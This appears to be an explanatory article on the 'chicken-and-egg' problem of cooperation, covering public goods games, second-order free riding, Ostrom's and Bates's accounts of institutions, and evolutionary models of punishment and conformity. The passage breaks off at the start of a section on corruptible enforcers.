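# The chicken-and-egg problem in cooperation: why institutions need cooperation and cooperation needs institutions

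## The circular problem and the ideas needed to follow it

The chicken-and-egg problem in cooperation is a circularity in explanations of how large groups of people work together. Institutions such as courts, fines, inspectors and rules for sharing a harvest can make it in each person's interest to cooperate. But people have to cooperate to set up these institutions, fund them, run them honestly and accept their decisions. If people cooperate only when an institution makes it in their interest, it is hard to see how the first institution started or why anyone maintains the existing ones. Many authors think the explanation starts with people who already regard themselves as one group. Others try to explain cooperation using only self-interest, reputation or competition between groups.

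The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987) argued in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'* that a system of sanctions can solve a cooperation problem, but creating and maintaining that system is itself a cooperation problem. Why should a rational egoist pay the taxes that support the police? Why should a villager go to the trouble of punishing a free rider, someone who benefits from what others provide without contributing, when she could leave the punishing to her neighbours?

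### A dilemma in numbers

A *social dilemma* is a situation where each person gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. The usual laboratory version is the *public goods game*. Players decide how much to pay into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and everyone gets an equal share, whether or not they paid in. Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each, the multiplier is 1.6, and, for simplicity, each player puts in everything or nothing.

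If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone defector does best. The other three put in 60, which grows to 96 and gives each player 24, so she ends with 44 because she also kept her own 20. Whatever the others do, contributing 20 tokens brings a player back only 8, which leaves her 12 tokens worse off than if she had kept them.

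Everyone holding back is therefore an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by being the only one to change. It is the only equilibrium of this game, though other games have several. Real players usually contribute more than this reasoning predicts, but they tend to contribute less in later rounds.

If anyone who holds back is fined 15 tokens, the lone defector gets 29 instead of 44, which is less than the 32 she would get by contributing. Any fine above 12 tokens makes contributing each player's best choice, so everybody contributes and nobody pays the fine.

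So far the fine has cost nothing. Suppose instead that it exists only if at least three of the four players commit, before the game, to each pay 4 tokens for it out of their earnings. Those who commit must pay even if fewer than three do. All four players contribute to the pot if the fine is in force, and none do otherwise. The table shows one player's final tokens.

| Others who pay for the fine | She pays | She does not pay |
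|---|---|---|
| None or one | 16 | 20 |
| Two | 28 | 20 |
| Three | 28 | 32 |

Putting tokens into the pot is *first-order cooperation*, as is limiting one's catch in a fishery. Paying into the fund that finances the fine is *second-order cooperation*, which means bearing a cost to support the institution that rewards or enforces first-order cooperation. If the fund has enough without her payment, a player ends up with 32 tokens by not paying and only 28 by paying. If she keeps her 4 tokens, she is a *second-order free rider*, even though she puts her full 20 into the pot like everyone else.

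In the middle row, however, exactly two others pay, so her payment decides whether the fine exists, and she gains by making it, 28 against 20. The payment game therefore has two kinds of stable outcome. Either nobody pays and there is no fine, or exactly three pay and the fourth rides free. Taylor stresses that many public goods problems have this more varied structure. In the game of Chicken, each player would rather the other did the work but would sooner do it herself than see it left undone. In an Assurance game, each is glad to cooperate if the other does. The fund has elements of both. Early payers need assurance that others will join them, and once two have paid, the remaining two are in a game of Chicken over who pays third. The incentive to pay is weaker in large groups. If a town needs 700 of its 1,000 households to pay, no household has much reason to think its payment will be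 the deciding one.

The fund is an example of *pool punishment*, which people pay for in advance through a common fund. In *peer punishment*, individuals punish others at their own cost. Both allow second-order free riders, which evolutionary models represent as a type that cooperates but never punishes.

### Two meanings of "institution"

An *institution* is a socially made set of rules, with roles and consequences attached, that changes what people gain or lose by their actions. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from irrigation villages in Nepal. When a villager breaks the water rules, the community pens one of his cows in the middle of the village until he pays a fine. Everyone knows whose cow it is, and the neighbours are allowed to milk it, so he loses reputation and milk as well as money. The milk may also give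 his neighbours a small private reason to want the rule enforced.

The definition draws on two ideas that Currie and colleagues set side by side. The first is that institutions are rules, such as a country's laws, which people take as given when they choose what to do. The fine of 15 tokens was an institution in this sense when it first appeared, because it came from outside the game and cost nobody anything. The second is that institutions are equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour that enforce themselves, as when everybody drives on the left because they expect everybody else to. In this sense, the institution in the example is the whole arrangement of three payers and one free rider. Some theorists hold that institutions are nothing but equilibria.

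The coffee boards of Uganda and Kenya in the 1970s, which Bates (2014) compares in *The New Institutionalism*, show why the difference matters. They worked under virtually identical statutes, but Uganda's board took up to 60 per cent of the revenue from coffee exports, while Kenya's took less than 10 per cent and turned much of that into services for the growers. One could not have predicted this contrast from the written rules alone. Bates traces it to the politicians in charge. Uganda's came from the arid north and spent the money there, while Kenya's came from the coffee regions and needed the growers' votes.

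Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist best known for studying communities that manage fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals, brought the two meanings closer together. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance* (Ostrom, 1990), a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, she defines institutions as working rules, those people actually use, monitor and enforce. She counts something as a rule only if most of the people it affects know of it and expect others to watch for breaches and punish them, so a law that nobody expects anyone to enforce does not qualify.

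Each meaning leaves part of the circular problem unexplained. A theorist who treats the fine as a given rule doesn't have to explain who pays the collector. A theorist who treats it as an equilibrium does, but an equilibrium explains only why people stay in a pattern, not how they got into it. The four players are also in an equilibrium when nobody pays for the fine.

### Founding, upkeep and shared identity

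The circular problem has two parts. The *founding problem* is how an institution can start in a population where few people cooperate. The *upkeep problem* is how an existing institution keeps its funding, its honest staff and the obedience of those under it. The essay *Rational choice institutionalism* (2016) likewise calls for an account of how rules emerge from individuals' conflicting aims, and another of how people with no inherent interest in the stability of those rules come to stabilise and enforce them.

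Solving one of these problems does not necessarily solve the other. After the Second World War, seventeen countries founded the International Whaling Commission, but it had no power to enforce its rules. Taylor recounts that its members often could not agree on the quotas that biologists recommended, and that some ignored the limits they had agreed on. Kenya's coffee board worked for longer, serving coffee growers until President Jomo Kenyatta died and power passed to Daniel arap Moi, whose home region grew grain. According to Bates, Moi sent auditors and prosecutors into the board and moved its funds to institutions that served grain farmers.

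Old and successful institutions have the opposite gap. Taylor cites a Swiss alpine village that has held pastures in common for more than five hundred years. This is strong evidence that an institution can be maintained, but much weaker evidence about how one is founded. Ostrom concedes that she does not know what the situation was in her own long-lived cases before people began to experiment with rules. A similar limit applies to *cultural group selection*, in which norms or institutions spread because the groups that have them last longer, grow faster or attract imitators. This process can explain how an institution spreads from group to group, but not how the first group came to have it.

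*Shared identity* is the most common candidate for what comes first. It means people's common understanding that they belong to the same group, with the expectations and loyalties that follow. A *group marker*, a visible or audible sign of membership such as dialect or dress, lets strangers recognise one another as members. If members also cooperate more readily than outsiders, markers can produce *assortment*, the tendency of cooperators to interact with each other more often than they would by chance. But shared identity doesn't guarantee cooperation, since even members of one family can fight over a well.

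Shared identity can help even purely self-interested people cooperate. Bates (1988), in *Macro-Political Economy in the Field of Development*, asked why African farmers, who had a common interest in better crop prices, so often organised along ethnic lines. He answered that this was easier, because ethnic associations and common languages already existed, whereas someone would have had to create a farmers' association from nothing. But groups formed this way tended to demand roads and clinics for their own members rather than higher prices for all farmers.

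Institutions can also change people's dispositions. *Crowding out* occurs when an external incentive makes people less willing to cooperate of their own accord. For example, a fine can weaken the goodwill that its founders relied on.

### Bates's objection and Ostrom's three puzzles

*Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's (2009) Nobel lecture, describes the simple division of labour that most economists and political scientists assumed in the mid-twentieth century. Markets supplied private goods, and for nearly everything else a government had to impose rules and taxes on self-interested citizens. The "new institutionalists" who followed studied a wider range of arrangements, but often explained them by saying that people adopt an institution because it leaves them better off, much as the parties to a social contract would.

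Bates criticized this reasoning in *Contra Contractarianism* (1988), which Ostrom quotes. He argued that an institution's benefits explain why people want it, but not why anyone supplies it. Even if the institution made everyone equally better off, it would be a collective good, so rational individuals would try to enjoy it without contributing. In his words, the institution "is subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve."

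Besides free riding, he pointed to disagreement over which arrangement to adopt. Even in an Assurance game, where cooperation holds once people reach it, players will disagree if the possible arrangements reward them unequally. In the four-player example, there are four ways to have three payers and one free rider. All four players prefer any of these to having no fine, but each likes best the one in which she is exempt. Taylor had set Assurance games aside as no real problem, arguing that rational players will settle on the outcome everyone likes best, but that works only where a single outcome is best for everyone.

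Ostrom points out that Bates presumes the second-order dilemma is no easier to solve than the first. This premise is the weaker part of his objection, because the second-order dilemma is sometimes easier. Contributing to the pot costs a player 12 tokens net whatever the others do, while supporting the fine costs 4 and leaves her better off when her support is decisive. Bates's argument therefore shows that people will not necessarily build an institution just because everyone would benefit from it, but it does not prove that self-interested people can never build one. Bates did not believe that himself, since he could see that some people do. He turned to work by the economist David Kreps and his associates, who had shown that a little uncertainty about another player's payoffs can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. A player can then benefit from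 signaling a willingness to cooperate, in the hope that others will reciprocate. Bates came to see trust and a sense of community as ways to get institutions supplied.

Ostrom divided the circular problem into three puzzles: supply, commitment and monitoring. Supply is Bates's question of who will go to the trouble of devising new rules. Commitment is the puzzle of why people would keep to the rules once they have agreed to them. An irrigator may sincerely agree to a water rota in a wet spring, but in a drought, taking water out of turn could save his whole crop. Ostrom writes the condition for keeping to the rule as C > B − S, where C is the return from complying, B the return from breaking the rule and S the sanction. With the numbers of the public goods game, this becomes 32 > 44 − S, which again requires a fine above 12. Monitoring matters because the sanction works only on those who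 get caught. If the players catch a defector half the time, the fine has to exceed 24 to deter someone who compares average returns.

To explain the problem of monitoring, Ostrom quotes the philosopher Jon Elster on workers who might keep a trade union together by ostracising those who refuse to join. Ostracism burdens the worker who practises it but benefits all the members, so a selfish worker leaves it to the others. Giving workers an incentive to take part would only create a third layer of enforcement, with its own free riders. The puzzles are also linked, because without monitoring nobody can make a credible commitment, and without credible commitments nobody has a reason to propose rules. If people can foresee that an institution will be hard to maintain, that is enough to stop them from founding it.

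Ostrom explains that the theory of the firm and the theory of the state each offer a way out by putting one person in charge. An entrepreneur or a ruler organises the others and keeps the surplus, and so has a personal interest in monitoring them and punishing those who break the rules. But Bates repeats a remark by the political scientist Barry Weingast that anyone powerful enough to create property rights is also powerful enough to violate them. And if a leader brings money or staff from an outside organisation, Taylor observes, somebody must already have solved the problem of building that organisation.

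Neither theory covers fishers or farmers of roughly equal standing who make their own rules, the people Ostrom wanted to understand. Some of these groups had made rules, followed them and monitored one another, while others had failed, so she concluded that existing theory was too pessimistic. She blamed theorists for treating every case as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person always does better by not cooperating, and for looking at only one level of rules. In practice, people use existing rules to change other rules. They may agree on a canal rota at a meeting whose procedures everyone accepts, or by talking in the local coffeehouse. Critics replied that this explains some rules by assuming others. Ostrom answered that an analyst can hold the deeper rules fixed in one analysis and study their origin separately. This suits most new institutions, which arise among people who already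 have some rules, but it leaves the earliest institutions unexplained.

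## Why cooperation among many strangers needs institutions

The chicken-and-egg problem exists only if large groups need institutions to cooperate. Small groups can often cooperate without courts, fines or inspectors. Evolutionary theorists have identified several mechanisms that let cooperation spread without them, chiefly help between relatives, returned favours and reputation, but each mechanism weakens as the group grows.

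### Relatives, favours and reputation

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping a relative when *rb > c*, where *r* is the relatedness between helper and relative, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *c* is the cost to the helper. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Field studies cited in *Dynamical Structure of a Traditional Amazonian Social Network* confirm that relatedness helps explain who supports whom in traditional societies.

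Suppose the tokens in the four-player public goods game stood for reproductive success. A player who contributes her 20 tokens ends up 12 worse off, while the other three gain 24 between them. If they are her full siblings, she breaks even, since half of 24 is 12. If they are her first cousins, their gain is worth only 3 to her. If she and her three siblings are instead in a group of 100 with the same multiplier of 1.6, her contribution brings each member 0.32 tokens, so she loses almost 20 and her siblings together gain less than 1.

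*Direct reciprocity*, the return of favours between the same two people, does not depend on kinship. In an example from *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, X gives up 1 to give Y 2, and Y returns the favour, so each gains 1. Y would gain more by taking the 2 and giving nothing back, but the prospect of further exchanges can deter her. Suppose they exchange favours simultaneously, and X never again helps a partner who has cheated. Cheating then brings Y 2 once, while returning favours brings her 1 each time, or 1/(1 − *w*) in total on average, where *w* is the chance after each exchange that there will be another. Y therefore does better by returning favours if *w* is above 1/2. In general, returning favours is better than cheating if *w > c/b*, where *c* is the giver's loss and *b* is the receiver's gain.

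The chance that two people meet again falls as the number of possible partners rises. If the 26 people in a camp pair up at random each day, any two of them meet about every 25 days. In a town of 1,001, they would meet about every 1,000 days, and by then one of them may have moved away or forgotten a favour the other did.

Reputation can sustain cooperation between people who never meet again, because others reward the helper. But someone has to see how people behave and report it truthfully, and people have to agree on what counts as good conduct. For instance, they must not mistake refusing to help a cheat for meanness. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998) uses simulations and analysis to derive a condition much like the one for direct reciprocity: the probability of knowing the other person's reputation must exceed the cost of helping divided by its benefit (*c/b*).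 Someone who can keep track of 150 people knows three-quarters of a village of 200, but only 15 per cent of a town of 1,000. In the town, the benefit of helping would have to be nearly seven times its cost.

### Reciprocity in groups of more than two

Public goods add a further difficulty. Someone who stops cooperating in a large group hurts everyone who contributed, whereas in a pair she hurts only the partner who cheated her. In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and his colleague Peter Richerson modelled groups drawn at random from a large population, where reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only if enough others contributed in the previous round. They found that the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

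The four-player game illustrates why. Suppose it lasts eleven rounds on average, and reciprocators keep contributing only if everyone else does. In a group with three other reciprocators, a reciprocator earns 32 tokens a round, or 352 in all. A free rider in her place would earn 44 in the first round and 20 in each of the other ten, or 244. In any other group, the reciprocator contributes once, stops, and ends up 12 tokens behind a free rider. She therefore does as well as a free rider overall if a tenth of her groups consist entirely of reciprocators. For all three of her partners to be reciprocators that often, reciprocators must make up about 46 per cent of the population (0.46 cubed is about 0.1).

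With the same multiplier, the break-even share is 3 per cent in pairs, 80 per cent in groups of ten and 98 per cent in groups of a hundred. Reciprocity in a large group can therefore be stable once almost everyone practises it, but a few reciprocators among free riders will die out. The break-even shares are lower when reciprocators are grouped together more often than chance would produce.

Making reciprocators more tolerant does not solve the problem. Suppose each member of a group of ten is willing to keep contributing as long as at least eight of the other nine do. Cooperation then survives one free rider, but she earns 48.8 tokens a round, more than the 32 she would earn by contributing.

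One objection is that real people can give some of what they have, not just all or nothing. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* models reciprocators who vary how much they contribute, which greatly widens the range of starting points from which reciprocity takes over. But reciprocators can realistically invade a population of free riders only when the return on a contribution is close to its upper limit. At that point contributors get nearly all of their money back, so there is hardly a dilemma.

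Group size can also affect cooperation when incentives stay the same. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) ran repeated games with different numbers of players. They fixed the payoffs for universal cooperation, universal defection, and a lone cooperator or defector, so that how much players had to care about the future for cooperation to be an equilibrium did not change with group size. Cooperation still fell as the number of players rose. They attribute the fall to strategic uncertainty, since it is harder to be confident that everyone will cooperate when there are more players.

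### What institutions change

Boyd, Richerson and others conclude from these limits that reciprocity cannot explain large societies and that something else must, such as cultural group selection. In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) argue instead that institutions make reciprocity work in groups of any size.

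The *folk theorem* is a family of results about repeated games. It applies when the game has no known end, players care enough about the future, and they know enough about one another's past actions. Under these conditions, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. In the public goods game, that payoff is the 20 tokens a player can always keep, and the threat of being pushed back to it deters players from deviating. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and the same conditions also permit many equilibria that are scarcely better than universal free riding.

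According to Powers and colleagues, institutions help in three ways. They let people agree on one of the better equilibria, as when irrigators in the Spanish *huertas* meet to decide who takes water when and who maintains the canals. They can also lengthen people's time horizons. Between 1200 and 1800, most villages in the Italian Alps that shared common land came to require a majority vote before anyone could buy or sell rights to it. This tied families and their descendants to the village and gave them a reason to care about its future. Finally, institutions spread information through appointed monitors, assemblies and records.

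The Law Merchant, a system of private judges in medieval Europe, kept records of disputes among traders who might never meet twice. A trader could pay to register a complaint against someone who had cheated him, or to check whether a prospective partner had disputes on record. The judge could fine a cheat but could not make him pay. The cheat still had a reason to pay, because he would lose future business if he did not.

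On this view, enforcement doesn't have to be a sacrifice. Some communities let whoever catches a cheat keep part of the fine, which gives monitors the private incentive that was missing in Elster's trade union. But Powers and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have drawbacks. Someone has to pay the judges, negotiation gets harder as groups grow and preferences diverge, and powerful members may bend the rules in their own favour. They reply that institutions exist, so the benefits must be able to outweigh these drawbacks. This is a fair point, but it doesn't answer Bates's objection.

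Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022), in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, extended the argument by comparing five kinds of society: mobile foragers, horticulturalists, farmers without a state, agrarian states and liberal democracies. They identified four features, or "levers", that keep reciprocity working as societies grow:

- **Nested grouping** divides a society into units such as clans, villages or work teams. Each unit is small enough for members to see what the others do, and whole units can reciprocate with one another.
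- **Decentralised enforcement and local information** let people act on what they know about their own dealings. Money helps, because a buyer who pays on the spot does not need a history of favours with the seller.
- **Centralised enforcement and coercive power** turn a game among many players into a game between two. A taxpayer who faces a tax office need not guess what thousands of other taxpayers will do in response to her.
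- **Rules** pick out one equilibrium among many, so that people do not have to work out afresh what to expect from each other.

Lehmann and colleagues conjecture that these four levers are necessary and sufficient for cooperation in groups of any size. They predict that larger societies will have more levels of grouping and rely more on central coercion, and that more diverse societies will need more rules. They say, for example, that a large, self-sufficient market society would refute their claims if it cooperated efficiently through reputation alone, without central coercive power.

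There is still little evidence for the conjecture. The comparison uses anthropological and historical accounts of broad types of society. It shows that the levers are present where cooperation is extensive, but not whether cooperation failed in individual societies when a lever was missing. Lehmann and colleagues also concede that central enforcers may abuse their power, which is the danger Weingast pointed out.

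### Experiments with and without enforcement

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of enforcement more cleanly. The best known are by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, who used the public goods game described earlier. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), 240 students played six rounds in which they could punish one another and six in which they could not. The experimenters regrouped them after every round so nobody met the same person twice. After learning what each group member had contributed, a player could punish another by paying 1 token to take 3 away from them.

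Without punishment, contributions fell from round to round, and by the last round about three-quarters of the players put in 5 tokens or fewer. With punishment, contributions rose, and in the last round more than three-quarters put in 15 or more. The order of the two conditions did not matter much, as groups that began without punishment raised their contributions as soon as it became available.

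About 84 per cent of the players punished someone at least once, although they paid to do it and would never meet that person again. So second-order free riding was much less common than pure self-interest would predict. But the experimenters had already done much of what an institution would normally do. They supplied accurate information about every contribution, guaranteed that each punishment took effect, and protected punishers from later revenge by reshuffling the groups. The experiment is strong evidence that enforcement can sustain cooperation among strangers, but it doesn't show that strangers would create those conditions themselves.

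*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) combines six decades of such research on public goods games and Prisoner's Dilemmas. One part of the meta-analysis compares average cooperation across studies, using 2,340 estimates from 229,528 participants. The other uses 909 estimates of the effect of changing one feature within a study. The table gives the main within-study results, from the paper's supplement. The effect size *d* is the difference in cooperation, measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.6 for punishment means that the average participant with punishment cooperates more than about 73 per cent of participants without it.

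| Change in the game | Effect on cooperation (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players can punish | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 91 |
| Players can reward | 0.46 | 0.19 to 0.73 | 20 |
| Players can communicate | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | 76 |
| Same partners instead of new ones | 0.46 | 0.11 to 0.81 | 10 |
| Larger group | −0.35 | −0.49 to −0.21 | 60 |
| Sharper conflict of interest | −0.49 | −0.63 to −0.35 | 43 |

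Punishment has the largest positive effect on cooperation, and it works better when the same people play together repeatedly. But its effect varies widely. Jin and colleagues' 95 per cent prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.64 to 1.84, so punishment could reduce cooperation in some settings. Communication has nearly as large an effect, even though it doesn't change anyone's payoffs, and it helps most when people's interests conflict most. The estimated effect of keeping the same partners is less certain, because it comes from only ten studies and shows signs of publication bias.

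When researchers compared groups within a study, larger groups cooperated less than smaller ones, but Jin and colleagues found no clear relationship across studies. Part of the reason may be that other things often change with group size. For example, if each token still returns 0.4 to every member when the group grows, a contribution creates more total benefit, which could offset the greater difficulty of coordinating. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that enforcement and communication raise cooperation than that group size alone destroys it.

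### How far informal norms reach

Small societies are the best evidence that people can cooperate without formal enforcement. Mobile foragers share meat, regulate marriage and contain violence without police or courts. According to Powers and colleagues, people in these societies discuss the rules of sharing and gossip about those who break them. They punish offenders with ridicule, ostracism and, in extreme cases, execution. Leaders mostly help the group reach agreement and cannot impose their own views.

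This shows only that a small group can do without formal enforcement. A rule about who gets which part of a kill, backed by ridicule, is still an informal institution. Arguably, counting every norm backed by gossip as an institution makes it almost trivial to say that cooperation needs institutions. The more informative question is when informal institutions stop being enough.

Lehmann and colleagues find no sharp threshold. Among horticulturalists, who live in settled villages and tend gardens, neighbours can still easily see who is not contributing, although local "Big men" begin to coordinate group work and acquire some power to coerce. The problem grows more serious in denser farming populations, even before states form. People no longer live in communal houses and cannot remember everyone's face or who has done them favours. Private property, early forms of money and leaders with real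 coercive power also appear in these populations.

How well people can observe each other therefore matters more than how many of them there are. Lehmann and colleagues cite Japan, where people are almost constantly observed by members of their own groups at school, at the office, in company housing and in their neighbourhoods. In this way, a large society can recreate some of the visibility of a forager camp. Institutions can also strengthen reputation where it is weak, as in a model announced in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *New Study Reveals the Social Leverage Effect* (2024).

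What an institution has to do also depends on the kind of cooperation. The Law Merchant could work without force because traders could refuse to deal with a cheat. But a flood wall protects even a household that refuses to pay for it, and the neighbours cannot take that protection away without flooding themselves. In a small village they can shame the household or stop helping it with the harvest, but in a city few people know who has paid, so someone has to keep the accounts and collect the money.

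## Why institutions need people who already cooperate

Whoever keeps the accounts and collects the money needs a wage and has many chances to cheat. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from rural Japan, where villagers shared forests that each of them had reason to overuse. Villages hired monitors, known as detectives, to spot and fine offenders. The villagers had to pay the detectives, and the detectives had to do their job faithfully instead of soliciting bribes or imposing unfair fines. Because the detectives could not watch the whole forest, most villagers also had to obey the rules when nobody was looking.

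Most institutions depend on people cooperating by paying for them, running them honestly and following their rules when no one is watching. If only people who already cooperate will do these things, the institution cannot be what made them cooperative.

Institutions can rarely afford to monitor everyone, so they need people who comply even when unobserved. If the players in the four-player game caught only one defector in ten, the fine would have to exceed 120 tokens to deter defection, six times what each player starts with. In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, the cultural evolution researcher Michael Muthukrishna (2018) points out that most people in the United States and Britain pay their taxes, although the chance of getting caught is low and the authorities could not prosecute widespread evasion. He suggests that people do not look for ways to cheat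 as long as there is some risk, the system seems fair and everyone else seems to comply. This is only part of the explanation, since employers deduct many people's tax before they could evade it. Still, a tax office can get by with pursuing a few evaders only because most people do not try to evade.

### How second-order free riders displace punishers

In evolutionary models of paying for enforcement, different types of people compete. A type becomes more common if it earns more than the others, usually because people copy those who do well. The simplest models have three types. *Punishers* pay into the pot and punish those who don't. *Contributors* pay into the pot but never punish, which makes them second-order free riders. *Defectors* do neither.

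Suppose each punisher in the four-player game spends 5 tokens to take 15 from every defector in her group. The table shows what each type earns in a group with one defector.

| Punishers | Contributors | Each punisher earns | Each contributor earns | The defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 19 | – | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 24 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 24 | 44 |

With two punishers in the group, the defector earns least, so the punishment works. But the contributor earns most, because she benefits from the punishment without giving up earnings to punish. If the group has no defector, punishers and contributors both earn 32. A contributor therefore never earns less than a punisher in the same group, and she earns more whenever there is someone to punish. As people copy the higher earners, contributors replace punishers. Once groups have only one punisher or none,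 defectors earn more than anyone else and take over.

Punishers can become rare even when no defectors are left. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014) point out in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* that punishers then behave just like contributors who don't punish, because there is nobody to punish. The two types earn the same, so their numbers drift at random. If punishers become rare, the next defectors to appear will face little punishment.

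Founding an institution is even harder. A lone punisher among three defectors gets back 8 tokens from the pot and spends 15 on punishing, so she ends up with −7. Each defector still has 13 after being punished.

Pool punishment changes this arithmetic because people pay in advance, even if nobody defects. In the earlier example, each payer ended up with 28 tokens and the non-payer with 32. Peer punishers, by contrast, lose nothing in a group without defectors. But advance payment also makes it easy to see who has not paid, and the fund can fine those people as well as defectors. A fine of 5 tokens would leave the non-payer with 27, one less than each payer.

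In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, the physicist Matjaž Perc (2012) simulated a fund of this kind. Players on a square grid play public goods games in groups of five with their neighbours. They start as a random mix of the three types, then copy neighbours, usually those who earn more. Each punisher pays 1 unit into the fund. Defectors pay a fine, and contributors pay either the same fine or a fraction of it.

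When contributors paid half the defectors' fine, they eventually wiped out the punishers at a full fine of 1.99, but the punishers wiped them out at 2.01. The threshold is 2 because a contributor's half fine then equals the 1 unit that a punisher pays into the fund, so neither type has an advantage. Where punishers won, cooperation could survive with multipliers below 3.74, the minimum it needed without punishment.

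Perc also compared the fund's income with the cost of fining everyone who deserved it. Income covered the cost only where second-order free riders had died out, although up to half of the population could still be defectors. He concludes that second-order free riders threaten the institution more than defectors do. They displace the people who pay for it, since the two types never coexisted for long.

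This result differs from the four-player fund, where three payers and one free rider were stable because the fine would have disappeared if any of the three had stopped paying. In Perc's population, as in a large town, no single payment is ever decisive. His result therefore applies to the upkeep of large institutions and suggests that they have to make payment compulsory.

The simulation does not show how such a fund could start. Fines continue even when the fund is in deficit and after the last punisher has disappeared. Perc admits that this is a simplification and that the all-or-nothing outcome is partly at odds with real life, where people who support enforcement live alongside people who do not. In other models, punishers survive through different mechanisms, for example because people can opt out of the game.

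### Who punishes those who do not punish?

Someone has to enforce compulsory payment. Peer punishers could punish contributors as well as defectors, but this costs them more tokens, so they would lose out to people who punish only defectors. Someone would then have to punish those people, and the same problem would recur at every further level.

A fund could try to stop this regress by fining its own non-payers, so that one payment covers both kinds of fine, but Sasaki and colleagues argue that this solution is circular. People will accept such a fine only if they already agree that failing to pay is an offence, which is the rule the fund was supposed to establish. Sasaki and colleagues conjecture that people sometimes assume someone did wrong because others punished him. If so, an early enforcer could create a rule by punishing a defenceless outsider who had broken none. They do not test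 this idea, and it does not explain why the enforcer would take on the burden of punishing, though that burden would be smaller if the victim could not hit back.

In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe three ways social scientists had avoided the regress of having to punish people who fail to punish others, and find none satisfactory. Many assumed that a state does the punishing, but states have not always existed. Others assumed that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but they always lose at least a little, and any loss revives the problem. A few assumed an endless series of punishments for failing to punish, which Henrich and Boyd consider a mathematical trick.

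### How weak conformity could end the regress

Henrich and Boyd's own reply requires only a finite number of orders of punishment. In their model, people in groups of *N* decide whether to contribute and then go through several stages of punishment. At the first stage they can punish defectors, at the second they can punish those who failed to punish at the first, and so on. People learn what to do at each stage by copying those who earn more and, to a lesser extent, the majority, a tendency Henrich and Boyd call *conformist transmission*. People who intend to contribute or punish fail to do so by mistake with a small probability *e*.

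If nearly everyone contributes and punishes, the only people to punish are those who defect by mistake. In a group of ten with an error rate of 2 per cent, there are on average 0.2 defectors per game. If punishing someone costs 1 token, a punisher earns only about 0.2 tokens less than someone who contributes but doesn't punish. Second-order punishment, which means punishing people who fail to punish, is necessary only when one person mistakenly defects and another mistakenly lets it pass, so it costs about 0.04 tokens. Third-order punishment costs about 0.008. Each further order multiplies the cost by roughly *Ne*, the group size times the error rate, which is 0.2 here.

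The pull of conformity does not shrink in this way, because it depends on how many people follow a practice, not on its cost. However weak it is, at some order it outweighs the cost of punishing. Enforcement then becomes stable from the top down. If people reliably punish at the third order, people no longer gain by shirking at the second, and so on down to the original contribution. The last step holds if the punishment a defector can expect from the whole group exceeds what she saves by defecting.

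This takes very little conformity. If a punishment costs its target three times what it costs the punisher, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, first-order punishment is stable when conformity has a weight of about 0.7 per cent in people's learning and success has the rest. Second-order punishment needs only about 0.13 per cent. Without any punishment, conformity would need a weight above 50 per cent to preserve cooperation, and at that level no new practice could spread, however useful. Henrich and Boyd also find that intermediate levels of conformity can sustain cooperation even where the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating. They suggest that this may be why Americans pay more tax than they would from fear of punishment alone.

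This answers the upkeep problem well in small groups, but less well as groups grow. The cost of punishing shrinks from one order to the next only if the error rate *e* is below 1/*N*. In a town of 1,000 people, that means fewer than one mistake per 1,000 decisions. With an error rate of 2 per cent, a punisher there would face about 20 offenders each time, and second-order punishment would cost her nearly as much as first-order punishment. In the model, the conformity needed for first-order punishment does not rise with group size, but this is because Henrich and Boyd measure every difference in earnings against the largest possible one, which grows with the group.

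People also have to see what the majority does before they can copy it, but the higher orders of punishment almost never happen, which is why they burden punishers so little. A villager may never find out whether her neighbours would punish someone for failing to punish a person who had failed to punish a thief. This difficulty disappears if conformity is strong enough to stabilise first-order punishment directly, as it would be at a weight of 0.7 per cent. Henrich and Boyd leave the actual strength of conformity to future empirical work.

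Conformity does not help to found an institution either. It favours whatever is already common, so in a population of defectors it works against the first punishers, who already lose the most by punishing. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that universal defection is also stable in their model, and that the model alone does not explain human cooperation. They use cultural group selection to explain how cooperation spreads once one group has achieved it.

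### When the enforcer takes bribes

Henrich and Boyd's punishers can forget to punish, but they cannot take bribes. *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (2017), by Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues, reports an experiment in which enforcers could. In it, 274 people in Canada played public goods games in groups of four to seven. Players had 10 points each, and in every round the computer picked one of them at random as leader. The leader could punish the others using points raised by a fixed tax.

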